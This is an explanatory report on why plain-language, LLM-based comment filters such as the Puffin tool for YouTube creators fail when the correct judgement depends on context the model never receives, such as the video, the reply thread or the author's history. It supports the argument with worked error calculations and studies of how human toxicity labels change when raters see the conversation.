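# Why content filters written as plain-language rules fail when the answer lies outside the comment

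## How a plain-language filter works and what it sees

A rule-prompted classifier is a language model that takes a written rule and an item of content and outputs whether the item falls under the rule. For example, the rule might be "remove comments that insult other viewers" and the item a comment under a YouTube video. People use these classifiers for content moderation (deciding which user posts stay up) and curation (picking out posts that someone wants to read). Writing the rule requires no programming skill or training data.

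A plain-language filter works only if the answer is somewhere in the text that the model receives, and for many ordinary rules it isn't. Whether a comment is off-topic depends on the video, and an insult may be aimed at someone named three replies higher up. In this report, the target comment is the one comment that the classifier has to judge. Outside context is any fact that bears on the judgement but is not in the words of the target comment.

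### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and written rules

The first automated moderation tools worked much like "find and replace", according to *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025). A keyword filter compares each comment with a list of forbidden words and catches the ones that match. YouTube still offers creators such a list, and may hold a comment for up to 60 days if it contains or closely matches a listed term, according to its help page *Learn about comment settings*. The list covers the whole channel, so a creator cannot block a word under only one video. Keyword filters are cheap and easy to understand, but people can dodge them with a small change of spelling, and they also catch innocent uses of a listed word.

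A trained classifier learns from examples. A company writes guidelines, people use them to label thousands of comments, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The model can then score comments that nobody has labelled. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the written policy itself is never given to the classifier. The model has to learn the policy indirectly, from what the comments labelled unsafe have in common. If the company changes its policy, it has to retrain the model, and the old labels often no longer fit. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling all the comments is often impractical.

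YouTube creators also have a classifier of this kind, with a fixed definition of what is bad and adjustable strictness. The "Basic" setting holds comments that may be spam, self-promotion, gibberish or otherwise inappropriate, and "Strict" holds more of them. A creator cannot give it her own definition of inappropriate. For *The Report Button is Just for Decoration*, Zhong, Nair and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 YouTube creators about harassment and found that they relied largely on the platform's moderation tools, their own online habits and the influence of fellow creators, because reporting abuse to YouTube seemed to achieve little.

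A rule-prompted classifier is a language model that receives the moderation policy in its prompt, the text that contains its instructions. Palla and colleagues at Spotify named this arrangement "policy-as-prompt". Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) criticise the approach in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, but they recognise its appeal: a moderator can reconfigure the system by editing a sentence, with no retraining. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a primer for the civil-society organisation ECNL, adds that the approach is easier to adopt because writing a prompt requires neither machine-learning expertise nor training examples. She also reports OpenAI's claim that moderation with GPT-4 cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. However, she warns that accuracy falls dramatically on material where context is critical, such as satire or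 reclaimed slurs, as it did with older classifiers.

Precision and recall are the main measures for testing whether filters that are easier to write also filter better. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter flags. Suppose a creator wants 50 of 1,000 comments removed, and her filter flags 60 comments, including 40 of those 50. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 950 of the 1,000 comments.

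Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, used these measures to compare the three kinds of filter. They asked 37 people with no programming experience to imagine that their videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant labelled 100 real YouTube comments as a personal answer key, then had 15 minutes to build a filter with each method: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and prompting a language model. The prompted filters had the best recall, more than 20 percentage points above both alternatives, while their precision did not differ significantly from either. On average, they reached 95% of their peak on a combined score of precision and recall within five minutes and barely improved after that.

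The participants' accounts help explain the gap in recall. One said that a keyword rule would require him to list all 1,000 words he did not want to see, but he could think of ten and leave the rest to a language model. Another wanted to remove personal attacks on organisations and compiled one list of insulting phrases and another of organisations, but found that a comment containing an item from each did not necessarily attack an organisation. A prompt can state directly that the insult must be aimed at the organisation.

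To simplify the task, the researchers left out every comment that replied to another. In this respect, the experiment was easier for prompts than a real comment section would be, and it offers no evidence about quarrels between commenters. Even so, one participant wrote a rule that depends on the surrounding conversation: "Remove off-topic texts such as self-promotion unrelated to the current conversation." Along with this rule, the model received a set of numbered comments and an instruction to return a 1 or a 0 for each, but not the conversation.

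### Puffin, step by step

In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) describe Puffin, a tool they built for YouTube creators to write filters for the comments on their videos. Puffin is worth studying closely because its designers wrote the prompt carefully and published how the system works.

A creator names her filter and describes in a line or two what it should catch. If she can't put it into words, she may paste in an example comment. Puffin uses a language model to expand this into a fuller description, which she can edit. It then shows her 20 comments and asks her to mark each one "catch" or "not catch". It selects these comments rather than picking them at random, because most comments have nothing to do with any given rule. The paper cites estimates that hate speech makes up less than 2% of posts on Twitter, now X, and that about 6% of Reddit comments break a broad set of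 norms. Puffin prefers comments on which the model's answers are inconsistent, because those are most likely to expose something vague in the description.

Puffin uses these labels to revise the prompt. The finished filter has an overall description, a set of positive rubrics (kinds of comment to catch), a set of negative rubrics (kinds to leave alone) and four example comments. In the paper's illustration, a creator called Sarah wants to find comments that share detailed knowledge of technology products. Her labels lead Puffin to add a negative rubric for comments that merely mention cost or difficulty. The designers stopped at four examples because more would make the filter harder for its owner to read and improve its performance only marginally.

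Once the filter is running, Puffin fetches new comments from the channel every hour and classifies them as follows:

1. It joins the creator's filter to a fixed system prompt, which is the same for everyone.
2. It adds a batch of five comments and asks the model for a prediction on each.
3. It repeats the request until it has five sets of predictions, shuffling the order of the comments each time.
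4. For each comment it takes the majority of the five answers.

Five requests for five comments is one request per comment, so voting takes no more requests than asking about each comment once on its own. The vote is needed because language models can give different answers to the same question, and their answers can shift with the order of the items in front of them. Voting smooths out much of this variation. The size of the majority is also a rough measure of confidence, so if the runs split three to two on a comment, the creator should probably look at it herself. But all five runs use the same words, so a unanimous vote shows only that the model interprets those words consistently.

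The creator decides whether Puffin holds a caught comment for review, deletes it, publishes it, sends a stock reply or does nothing. Doing nothing suits creators who only want to collect interesting comments. When the creator finds a mistake, she can explain what went wrong and choose among suggested revisions of the prompt. She can also review clusters of similar mistakes, label more comments or rewrite the description by hand.

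In a laboratory test, 16 social-media users built filters in this way for either political hate speech or comments about food culture. After three rounds of refinement, an average of about 72% of the comments a filter caught were ones its user had labelled as belonging there (precision), and it caught about 60% of all the comments the user had labelled that way (recall). A fully automatic method of improving prompts did about equally well, but all 16 participants preferred to be involved in the refinement.

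### What reaches the model

When Puffin's model judges a comment, it receives the fixed instructions, the creator's description and rubrics, her four examples, and the text of the target comment along with four others. It does not receive the video, the comment that the target comment replies to (if there is one), the number of likes and dislikes, or anything about what the commenter has posted before. It also cannot tell who the creator is unless she writes that into her description. Wang and colleagues observe that personal content filters in general treat each comment independently, so Puffin is typical in this.

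Puffin groups comments to reduce the number of requests, so the four other comments in a batch may be unrelated to the one being judged. They are not a substitute for the thread, meaning a comment together with its replies and the record of who replied to whom. Even if a comment and its reply landed in the same batch, nothing in the described procedure would mark them as such. The shuffling is partly meant to stop neighbouring comments from influencing a prediction, which is sensible for unrelated comments but would scramble a real exchange.

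The missing facts fall into four kinds, and each of them matters to filters that creators actually made with Puffin.

| Kind of outside context | What it includes | Filters that can depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Media | The video itself: its title and subject, what people say in it, what it shows | "Irrelevant comments", "Questions about featured products" |
| Thread | The parent comment (the one being answered), the other replies, who is talking to whom | "Personal attacks" |
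| Author | Author history: what the account has posted before, how often and where, and how old it is | "Spam", "Self-promotion" |
| Community | Local norms and jokes, how the audience received a comment, earlier decisions by moderators | "Inappropriate tone" |

Community context is the hardest of these to define. Neumann and colleagues stress that the same words mean different things in different communities, and that a volunteer moderator draws on her knowledge of the community when she applies a rule. Puffin gives the model a little of this context, since the description and the labelled examples record one creator's taste. It provides nothing comparable for the media, the thread or the author. A language model has also learned a good deal about politicians, products and common scams from its training text, and can use that knowledge without help, but that text cannot include which video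 went up this morning or who replied to whom underneath it.

Other systems accept written policies similarly. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of safety categories and labels posts safe or unsafe. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone may download and run. OpenAI says the model takes a policy and the content to classify under it, then returns a conclusion and its reasoning. Its suggested uses include finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and screening out fake-looking reviews on a review site.

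The content can be a single message or a full chat, so a developer who wants the model to judge a reply in light of its thread can include the thread. But the developer has to fetch it, because the model works only on what arrives in those two inputs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes the models as text-only, so a video could enter only as words, such as a title or a transcript. Whether the model can detect the fake reviews can depend on what the developer includes. Some are recognizable from their wording, but others look ordinary until one learns that the same account praised 40 rival products in a day.

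### Ten creators, three weeks

Wang and colleagues tested Puffin outside the laboratory with 10 YouTube creators, whose audiences ranged from fewer than 500 subscribers to more than a million. Their channels covered topics including gaming, science, travel and life with a disability. Each week for three weeks, each creator was asked to make at least one new filter, check the caught comments every other day and revise the filters at least three times. The creators also filled in weekly surveys and gave a long interview at the end. They made 41 filters in total, 23 for moderation and 18 for curation.

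The model was gpt-4-1106-preview, an early version of GPT-4 from November 2023. A current model would probably make fewer reading mistakes, such as missing sarcasm, but it would still receive the same input.

Most of the creators were satisfied. In surveys, they agreed that the filters were easy to set up and understand, and six of the ten wanted to keep using Puffin or were interested in doing so. The others usually said they had too few comments to need it. One creator, whose channel covers natural disasters, built a filter for people pushing political agendas and conspiracy theories, and said YouTube's own settings had never offered him anything so specific. Another made separate filters for suggestions and constructive criticism, and was impressed that Puffin could tell them apart. These responses show how the filters seemed to their owners, but the field study had no comparison group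 and reported no precision or recall, so a creator might have been pleased with a filter without noticing that it missed half of its targets.

Creators did notice, without help, that filters did not perform well when they needed context beyond the comment. They complained that a filter meant to remove comments irrelevant to their videos was largely ineffective, because the model had no information about the videos. They also complained that a filter for personal attacks could not distinguish viewers insulting each other from someone insulting the creator. Creators who wanted to catch spam asked for the number of comments an account had posted, which Puffin did not consider.

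## Why better wording cannot replace a missing fact

The creators who tested Puffin could rewrite a filter as often as they liked, but no rewrite gave it information about what was in their videos or who was insulting whom. If two comments have the same words but different right answers, a filter that receives only the words has to treat them alike, so it gets one of them wrong.

The problem is easiest to see in short comments. "Great argument!" can be praise or a sneer, and *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) uses it as an example of a comment that is hard to judge alone. It was a reply on a Wikipedia discussion page to someone who had just called another editor stupid. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile but was a reply to someone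 who had asked for the title of a film.

### The error that remains

Suppose a share p of the comments with the same exact text break the rule. If the filter flags that text, it is wrong about the 1 − p that were harmless, and if it leaves the text alone, it is wrong about the p that broke the rule. Its lowest possible error rate on these comments is therefore min(p, 1 − p). Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected error then lies between p and 1 − p.

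Averaging over all texts, with common texts counting for more, gives the irreducible error. This is the share of mistakes that even the best possible classifier makes with the information it is given:

irreducible error = average over texts t of min(p, 1 − p)

Statisticians also call it the Bayes error. It is zero if the words always determine whether a comment breaks the rule, and it reaches its maximum of one half if every text is as likely to break the rule as not. Most comments are long enough to be unique, but the argument doesn't need duplicates. For a unique comment, p is the probability that those words break the rule, across all the situations in which somebody might have posted them.

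Suppose a creator's rule is "remove insults aimed at me", and her latest video has 1,000 comments. Twenty insult her by name. Another 50 are insults such as "you're pathetic", whose wording doesn't show who the target is. Of these, 15 are aimed at the creator and 35 at other viewers. The remaining 930 comments are harmless. For the 50 unclear insults, the probability p that the creator is the target is 15/50, or 0.3, so the best possible filter makes 0.3 × 50 = 15 mistakes, an irreducible error of 1.5% across all 1,000 comments.

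The table shows her options, assuming that the filter handles the other 950 comments perfectly.

| What the filter does with the 50 unclear insults | Mistakes | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags none of them | 15 | 98.5% | 100% | 57% |
| Flags half of them at random | 25 | 97.5% | 61% | 79% |
| Flags all of them | 35 | 96.5% | 50% | 100% |
| Receives the target of each insult | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

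The filter that never flags the 50 is right about 98.5% of comments, but it misses 15 of the 35 violations. The creator may still prefer to flag all 50, which would catch those 15 but also remove 35 harmless comments. If she thinks missing an insult is k times as bad as removing a harmless comment, flagging them all is better when 15k is more than 35, or k is above about 2.3. She can write this preference into her rule, and the filter may follow it. Rewording the rule can move her between the first three rows, but she needs the missing fact to reach the last one.

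Having only part of the missing fact would also help. Suppose 20 of the unclear insults are directly under the video, 12 of them aimed at her, and the other 30 are replies to viewers, only 3 of them aimed at her. A filter that received each comment's reply status would flag the first group and leave the second. It would wrongly flag 8 comments and miss 3, making 11 mistakes instead of 15. In principle, extra information can't raise the irreducible error, because the best possible classifier can ignore it, but it may make a real model less accurate.

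### Longer rules, more reasoning and voting

A more careful rule, such as "catch an insult only if it is aimed at me, and leave alone insults between viewers", is better because it states which fact matters, but it does not supply that fact. The model receives the same rule with every comment, so two comments with the same words are still identical inputs, even when they are aimed at different people.

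A rule can supply a missing fact only if that fact holds for every comment. The creator can list her name and nicknames in the description, which makes it clear that an insult containing a nickname is aimed at her. She can't list the person each viewer was replying to, because that changes from one comment to the next.

Puffin's repair process has the same limit. As Wang and colleagues explain, the revisions it suggests can only add or rewrite a positive or negative rubric, so they change only the wording. If the creator marks one "you're pathetic" as "catch" and another as "not catch", no edit can match both labels. If the two insults differ slightly, an edit may fit that accidental difference and fail on the next comment.

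More reasoning helps when the words contain a clue. "Your editing is pathetic" is probably aimed at whoever made the video, and a model that works through the sentence may notice this when one that answers immediately doesn't. Such reasoning can bring a model closer to the best possible classifier but not past it, because the model has only the rule, the comment and its general knowledge, and all of these are the same for two identical comments. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that no processing of a message can add information about where it came from.

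A model that reasons without the fact can also produce a plausible but wrong guess. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, asked language models to interpret messages from cybercrime-related groups on the chat platform Discord. One message was "How much djs left?" A model interpreted "djs" as having to do with discounts, but it meant David Jones, an Australian department store.

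Majority voting reduces a different kind of error, inconsistency between runs, by making the model more likely to give the answer it already favored. If a model flagged each of the 50 unclear insults in 20% of runs, independently, a single run would wrongly flag 7 and miss 12 on average, for 19 mistakes. With five runs and a majority vote, as in Puffin, it would flag each insult about 6% of the time and average about 16 mistakes. More runs would lower the average toward 15, but not below it. If the model instead flagged each insult in 80% of runs, five-run voting would raise the average from 31 mistakes to about 34.

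Agreement between runs does not reveal a missing fact. A model that tends to leave "you're pathetic" alone may do so in all five runs for all 50 insults, including the 15 it should have caught. Puffin is also least likely to show the creator these missed comments for labeling. After it runs out of comments that split the vote, it selects ones the model flagged, so comments the model never flagged come last.

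*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) shows that a model can label comments consistently without labelling them correctly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, labelled a sample of about 60,000 news comments twice, and only 2.4% of its flags changed. But in the full collection of 1.25 million comments, it flagged 22% as toxic, while the majority of human raters flagged 7.6%. The raters and the model both judged each comment on its own, so a missing fact can't explain the gap. The model was consistently applying a different standard from the raters'.

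### Four causes of error

Haiku's errors show that a filter can fail even when it has all the necessary facts. Separating a missing fact from three other causes of failure is useful because rewriting the rule can fix some of those causes.

A missing fact is something about a particular comment that the answer depends on but the input does not contain, such as whom "you're pathetic" is aimed at or, sometimes, who wrote the post. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the insulted group have reclaimed for use among themselves. They asked 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities whether they would report a post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For some posts, the answer changed depending on whether the author belonged to the group.

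A filter needs better wording when its rule is vague, meaning that the rule's author has not settled what it covers. Sarah, the creator in Wang and colleagues' illustration, counts electric vehicles as technology products, but a language model might not. Sometimes the author has not noticed the gap. One creator in the field study thought he knew which comments he wanted to catch, but found while labelling examples that his preferences were not clearly formed.

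A model can misread a clear rule even when the comment contains everything needed to apply it. Yue traces many of Haiku's false alarms to the word "you". The model called the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but changed its answer when "they" replaced "you". Among comments that most human raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. A better model or an added instruction or example might fix this.

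An unwritten norm is a standard that members of a community apply but haven't written into the rule. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), people from eight groups that are often targets of abuse rated posts about their own group, and outsiders rated the same posts. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of them. Both had the same text, so the difference lay in their standards. Unlike a missing fact, a norm applies to many comments, so somebody could in principle write it down once.

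That only works if the community agrees. Chance and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether to report a post, alpha was 0.18 when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group and 0.15 when they assumed otherwise. Giving a filter the author's identity would supply a relevant fact, but most of the disagreement would remain.

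### Testing for a missing fact

A simple test separates these causes. A person reads only what the model received, which is the rule, any examples and the text of the comment, with no link to the video or thread. They answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", then see the video and thread and answer again. The creator is a poor choice of tester for her own recent comments, since she may remember the thread.

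| Cause | What happens in the test | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The person cannot tell, or changes their answer after seeing the surroundings | Giving the filter the fact |
| Vague rule | People understand the comment but disagree about what the rule covers | Rewriting the rule |
| Misread rule | People readily reach the right answer from the same input | A better model, a clearer instruction or an example |
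| Unwritten norm | Members of the community answer differently from outsiders, or from each other | Writing the norm down, if there is one |

Okatsu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 100 Discord messages. They chose messages that looked hard to understand, so their results don't show how common such messages are. Three graduate students wrote down what each message meant, first from the message alone, then with the 20 messages before and after it, and finally with the channel's full history, web searches, dictionaries and help from a language model. Other students compared these readings with a reference that an information security expert had reviewed.

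On average, the students understood 2.7 of the 100 messages from the text alone and 5.3 when they could also see the nearby messages. With the full history and outside sources, they understood 62.7. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the same three students had agreed on the reference readings together. They also used the history and the outside sources at the same time, so it is unclear how much each one helped. Even then, some messages remained unclear. For example, nobody could work out what "rw" meant in "Lemme google rw".

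The test's second question, asked after the person has seen the comment's context, matters because people guess too. In the final round, the students' average confidence was 78.5 out of 100 for their correct readings and 75.8 for their wrong ones. Someone who feels sure about a comment may still lack the fact that would change their mind.

The experiment also shows how the test can mislead. Given only the message, GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of the two models that Okatsu and colleagues tried, matched the reference on 37 messages, far more than the students did. It had probably learned slang that they didn't know. The person taking the test therefore needs to know the community's language, or mistakes that come from not knowing it will be attributed to missing context.

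### How often context changes human verdicts

In 2020 and 2021, several teams studied how often people judge a comment differently when they can read the conversation around it. Most studied toxicity, which Pavlopoulos and colleagues define roughly as rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group of crowd workers judged each comment alone, and a separate group also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion. Three people from each group rated each comment. The two groups reached different verdicts on 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group that saw the context judged nine of these toxic and four non-toxic. Because the groups were made up of different people, some of these differences may be ordinary disagreement between raters.

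In early trials, workers who received more of the conversation tended to ignore all of it. To get workers to use the context, the researchers therefore showed them only the parent comment and the title, and made them compare the parent comment's toxicity with that of the target comment.

They also collected a larger set of 20,000 comments, half rated with context and half without. Raters judged 1.5% of the comments toxic with context and 0.6% without. This agrees with the small experiment, but the two halves contained different comments, so the difference can't show how many verdicts changed.

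Xenos and colleagues used 10,000 comments from news sites that people had already rated without seeing the parent comment. Five new raters then judged each one with the parent in view. The majority verdict stayed the same for 94.7% of comments. The toxicity score, which is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Some of these changes come from the different number of raters. If one of ten original raters called a comment toxic, its score was 10%, which five raters cannot produce.

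Xenos and colleagues found that raters called fewer comments toxic when they saw the context. The earlier Wikipedia study found the opposite, though Xenos and colleagues describe the two results as consistent. Yue's later count from the same news comments shows an apparently large drop, from 7.2% of replies called toxic by the original raters to 1.2% by those who saw the parent comment. The two sets of raters came from separate projects, however, so the parent comment may not account for the whole difference.

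In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) controlled for this better. They had crowd workers rate 8,018 tweets, first with the preceding tweets and, three months later, without them. They used the same pool of workers and collected three judgements per tweet in both rounds. The workers called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they read them alone, but only 800 (10%) with context.

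Much of the change involved swearing. The correlation between a tweet containing a swear word and raters calling it abusive fell from 0.77 without context to 0.39 with it. One tweet, for example, seems to end a phone call with a curse, but the context shows it was a joking reply to a friend who had described the angry call they were about to make.

In the study, raters judged 12% of tweets abusive when shown with one preceding tweet and 6% when shown with more than five. But tweets from long threads also looked less abusive when shown alone. After accounting for this, context reduced abusive verdicts by 42% for tweets with one preceding tweet and by 56% for those with more than five, a smaller difference than the raw percentages suggest.

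The sample may also exaggerate the fall. The tweets dated from 2017, and by 2019 the researchers could retrieve only 38% of those labelled abusive in the original dataset, compared with 55% of the rest. If Twitter or the users who posted them had removed the most abusive tweets, harmless swearing would make up a larger share of what was left.

Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, re-examined these tweets to find out why the verdicts had changed. They counted 1,070 changed verdicts, about 13% of the total, of which 81% went from toxic to non-toxic. One of the researchers read every changed case and judged that context had been necessary in 55% of them. In another 21%, the raters who lacked context had simply made a mistake, and in 10% context had misled the raters. The remaining 14% were unclear. By this one reader's count, context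 was needed to correct the verdict on about 7% of all the tweets. The other studies did not check for this, and their figures probably include some rater error too.

This analysis also suggests why context makes some tweets seem toxic and others non-toxic. In a sample of tweets whose labels changed, those that became non-toxic mostly followed neutral conversation and tended to contain swearing without hostile intent. Those that became toxic most often followed something negative. Showing raters the context will therefore reduce the number of abusive labels in a collection full of friendly swearing and increase it in one full of polite sarcasm.

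Labels change more often when researchers select comments likely to involve hate. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022), separate groups of workers labelled 6,846 Reddit comments as hate, counter-hate (a reply that opposes hate) or neutral, with and without the parent comment visible. The researchers had found the comments by searching for hateful words in either the comment or its parent. Of the comments labelled hate with the parent visible, 43% had a different label without it. For counter-hate, the figure was 74%. These percentages follow the paper's table, but its text describes them in the opposite direction.

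More recent work has added little on how often real conversations change a verdict. Two papers on detecting abuse in context, *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) and *Graphically Speaking* (2025), still use the 2020 and 2021 counts for this question. Suvarna and colleagues collected new human ratings in 2025, but the posts were machine-generated and GPT-4o wrote the surrounding comments. Adding context moved labels towards toxic for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and away from toxic for the other five groups. The ratings confirm that context can move labels in both directions, but invented conversations can't show how often this happens in real ones.

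The studies from 2020 and 2021 also tested older trained classifiers, such as versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding the parent comment. They suggested that too few comments depended on context for the models to learn how to use it, or for any improvement to show in the average. Xenos and colleagues tested Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and found that adding the parent comment reduced errors only on comments whose ratings were sensitive to context.

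Menini and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.89 on a combined measure of precision and recall for single tweets, and about 0.76 when it received the context. The labels also changed, from those of people who had read only the tweet to those of people who had read the conversation. Matching the second set is harder, partly because swearing is a less reliable clue, so the drop does not show that context made the classifier worse at the same task. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* nevertheless takes the drop as evidence that crudely adding context can do more harm than good.

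Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, whether seeing its parent comment would change its rating. About 80% of the time, the model ranked a context-sensitive comment above one that wasn't. So a comment's words can indicate that a fact is missing even when they don't reveal the fact. A filter would need that indication to answer "cannot tell".

### A low average and a high miss rate

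Adding context changes about 5% of verdicts. This average understates how much context matters for some comments, because most comments are harmless with or without it.

In the small Wikipedia experiment, the raters who saw no context agreed with those who did on almost 95% of all comments, but they missed nine of the 16 that were toxic in context, which are the comments a filter exists to find. They also called 11 comments toxic, four of which the other group cleared. The table gives the same comparison for the other studies that allow it, taking the verdict with context as the right one. Some of its figures combine published numbers.

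| Study | All verdicts that changed | Violations missed without context | Flags that context overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Wikipedia | 5% | 56% (9 of 16) | 36% (4 of 11) |
| Menini and colleagues, with Anuchitanukul and colleagues' count of changes, Twitter | 13% | 25% (about 200 of 800) | 59% (about 870 of 1,472) |
| Yu and colleagues, Reddit, hate only | about 38% | 43% | about 36% |

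The Wikipedia percentages are based on very few comments, and all three rows include some ordinary disagreement between raters. Still, in the Wikipedia and Twitter studies, the share of violations that people missed without context was well above the overall rate of change. The contrast is similar in the Contextual Abuse Dataset, another collection of Reddit posts, whose annotators recorded whether they had needed context to recognise abuse. They needed it for about 6% of all entries but about a third of the abusive ones, based on the totals that Anuchitanukul and colleagues give.

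A filter's accuracy also depends on the rule. Toxicity is fairly easy to detect from the comment alone, because many toxic comments contain a slur, a threat or an obvious insult. The creator in the worked example had 20 such comments among her 35 violations. If nobody had insulted her by name that week, the same filter would still have been right about roughly 98.5% of comments, but it would have missed every insult aimed at her. A rule against irrelevant comments is even further from what these studies measured, because relevance depends on the video, which the filter never receives.

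## Relevance: when the rule refers to a video the filter has not seen

Two of the ten creators who tested Puffin wrote rules that almost always require knowing what is in the video to judge a comment. One, who had a small gaming channel, wanted to collect comments that referred to something in his videos. He told Wang and colleagues that the system did not seem to understand the videos' content. The other, who made videos about culture, science and self-help, wanted to remove comments irrelevant to the video. He found the filter largely ineffective and suggested adding information about the video, which Puffin's model never received.

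Relevance is a relation between a comment and a video, so a filter that receives only the comment cannot judge it. The filter can judge instead whether the comment resembles typical off-topic comments. Adverts for cryptocurrency and arguments about elections are out of place under most videos, so it will catch many of them. But it may also remove a comment about an election from a video about that election, and it will probably keep a thoughtful remark on sourdough under a phone review. The gaming creator's filter could pick out comments that sounded like references to a video, such as "that last jump!", but could not check whether the video had a jump in it.

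A creator whose channel has a single subject can partly solve this by naming the subject in the rule. If she writes that her videos are about chess, the filter can remove comments about football, but it still has no information about which game she analysed in Tuesday's video. On a channel that covers culture, science and self-help, even the subject changes from one video to the next.

### One comment under three videos

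Suppose someone posts "the bridge at 4:10 is wrong" under three videos. Under a guitar lesson, the bridge is a section of the song, and the commenter is correcting the chords. Under an engineering video, it is a structure, and the narrator may have named one bridge while showing another. Under a recipe for lentil soup, the comment was probably posted by mistake. A filter that removes irrelevant comments should keep the first two and remove the third. If it has only the comment's text, it will make the same decision all three times and get at least one wrong.

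Different pieces of information about the video would help in different ways.

| What the filter receives | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Whether "bridge" probably means music or a structure | Whether the soup video happens to include a bridge |
| Description | Songs, places or chapters that the creator listed | Anything she didn't list |
| Transcript with times | What people said around 4:10 | A wrong chord or picture that nobody mentioned |
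| Sampled frames (still pictures taken at intervals) | Whether a bridge is visible, perhaps behind the cook | Sounds, and events between two frames |
| Soundtrack | Which chords the teacher played | Whether they are wrong, unless the model knows the song |
| The timestamp "4:10" | Where in the video to look | What happens there |

The timestamp is useful only when combined with other information in the table, though the length of the video is sometimes enough. If the video lasts three minutes and the timestamp is later than that, the comment must refer to something else. It is easy to sample too few frames. Sixteen evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video are about 38 seconds apart, so a five-second shot of a bridge will usually fall between them.

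Jokes are difficult to judge even when the filter can see the right moment of the video. *MMR-V* (2025), a set of test questions about videos, includes a task where a model must pick the comment most likely to make viewers laugh. In one question, the correct answer is "Is there a Walmart beneath the river?", while most of the other ten options mention fish, water or swimming. A filter that compared each comment's subject with the video's might well remove the Walmart joke and keep the weaker ones.

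"Relevant" is also a vague word. "Great video!" fits almost any video, and a viewer's childhood memory of a town may be off-topic or exactly what a travel creator hopes to read. One of the Puffin creators made a filter to find viewers' stories about places she had visited. A creator can state in the rule whether such comments count as relevant.

### What models get from each part of a video

Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, gave six freely downloadable models the same videos in up to nine forms and compared the models' answers with those of human coders. The forms included the caption and other metadata alone, a transcript, still frames with sound, and the video file. The questions were about the videos rather than the comments, but a relevance filter needs many of the same facts. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible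 answer and averages the results. A perfect score is 1.

Models could answer questions about what a news story covered fairly well from text. In a test on 150 German TikTok news videos, the researchers break down the results by type of input for three models. The best score from metadata alone was 0.67, averaged across seven such questions, and the same model reached 0.80 when it also had the speech and on-screen text. Pictures mattered much more for questions about the visual set-up. When asked whether a journalist was visible, models scored an average of 0.36 higher with frames and sound than with text on the full set of 603 news videos.

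*A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026) reports a similar result for symbols. The researchers turned each video into a text document containing its metadata, transcript and written descriptions of frames. In their validation sample, 18 videos received labels for visual symbols or clothing, such as flags, but 11 of them lost those labels when the researchers left out the frame descriptions.

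However, a model may receive a fact without using it. Pipal and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemma models directly whether 30-second clips contained music. In the main test, the models answered yes for no more than 2% of the clips, while human coders had heard music in 72% of the full videos. The gap is probably too large to be explained by clips that happened to contain no music. Both models could process sound, since they transcribed English speech well. Given the soundtrack of the guitar lesson, such a model might transcribe everything the teacher said and still miss the wrong chord.

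Giving a model both text and video also rarely helped much. Across the 36 combinations of model and task group, using both beat the better input alone by at least 0.02 in only 14% of cases, and the median change was about zero. But the two inputs led to different mistakes. Always choosing the correct answer when either input produced it would have given a median gain of 0.07. The models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so larger ones may combine the inputs better.

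Using 32 frames instead of 16 changed the average news score by at most 0.01, and using only four lowered it by up to 0.04. These small differences are reassuring for a comment about a video's general subject, but not for one about a particular moment. Most inputs also covered only the first two minutes, so they would not have included the bridge at 4:10.

Models can also miss tone of voice. According to *MuVaC* (2026), general-purpose models do poorly on sarcasm partly because most of them sample a video as images and ignore its sound. In Pipal and colleagues' test on 650 sitcom clips, removing the sound lowered the sarcasm scores of three of the six models by 0.07 to 0.16, so at least some models do use sound.

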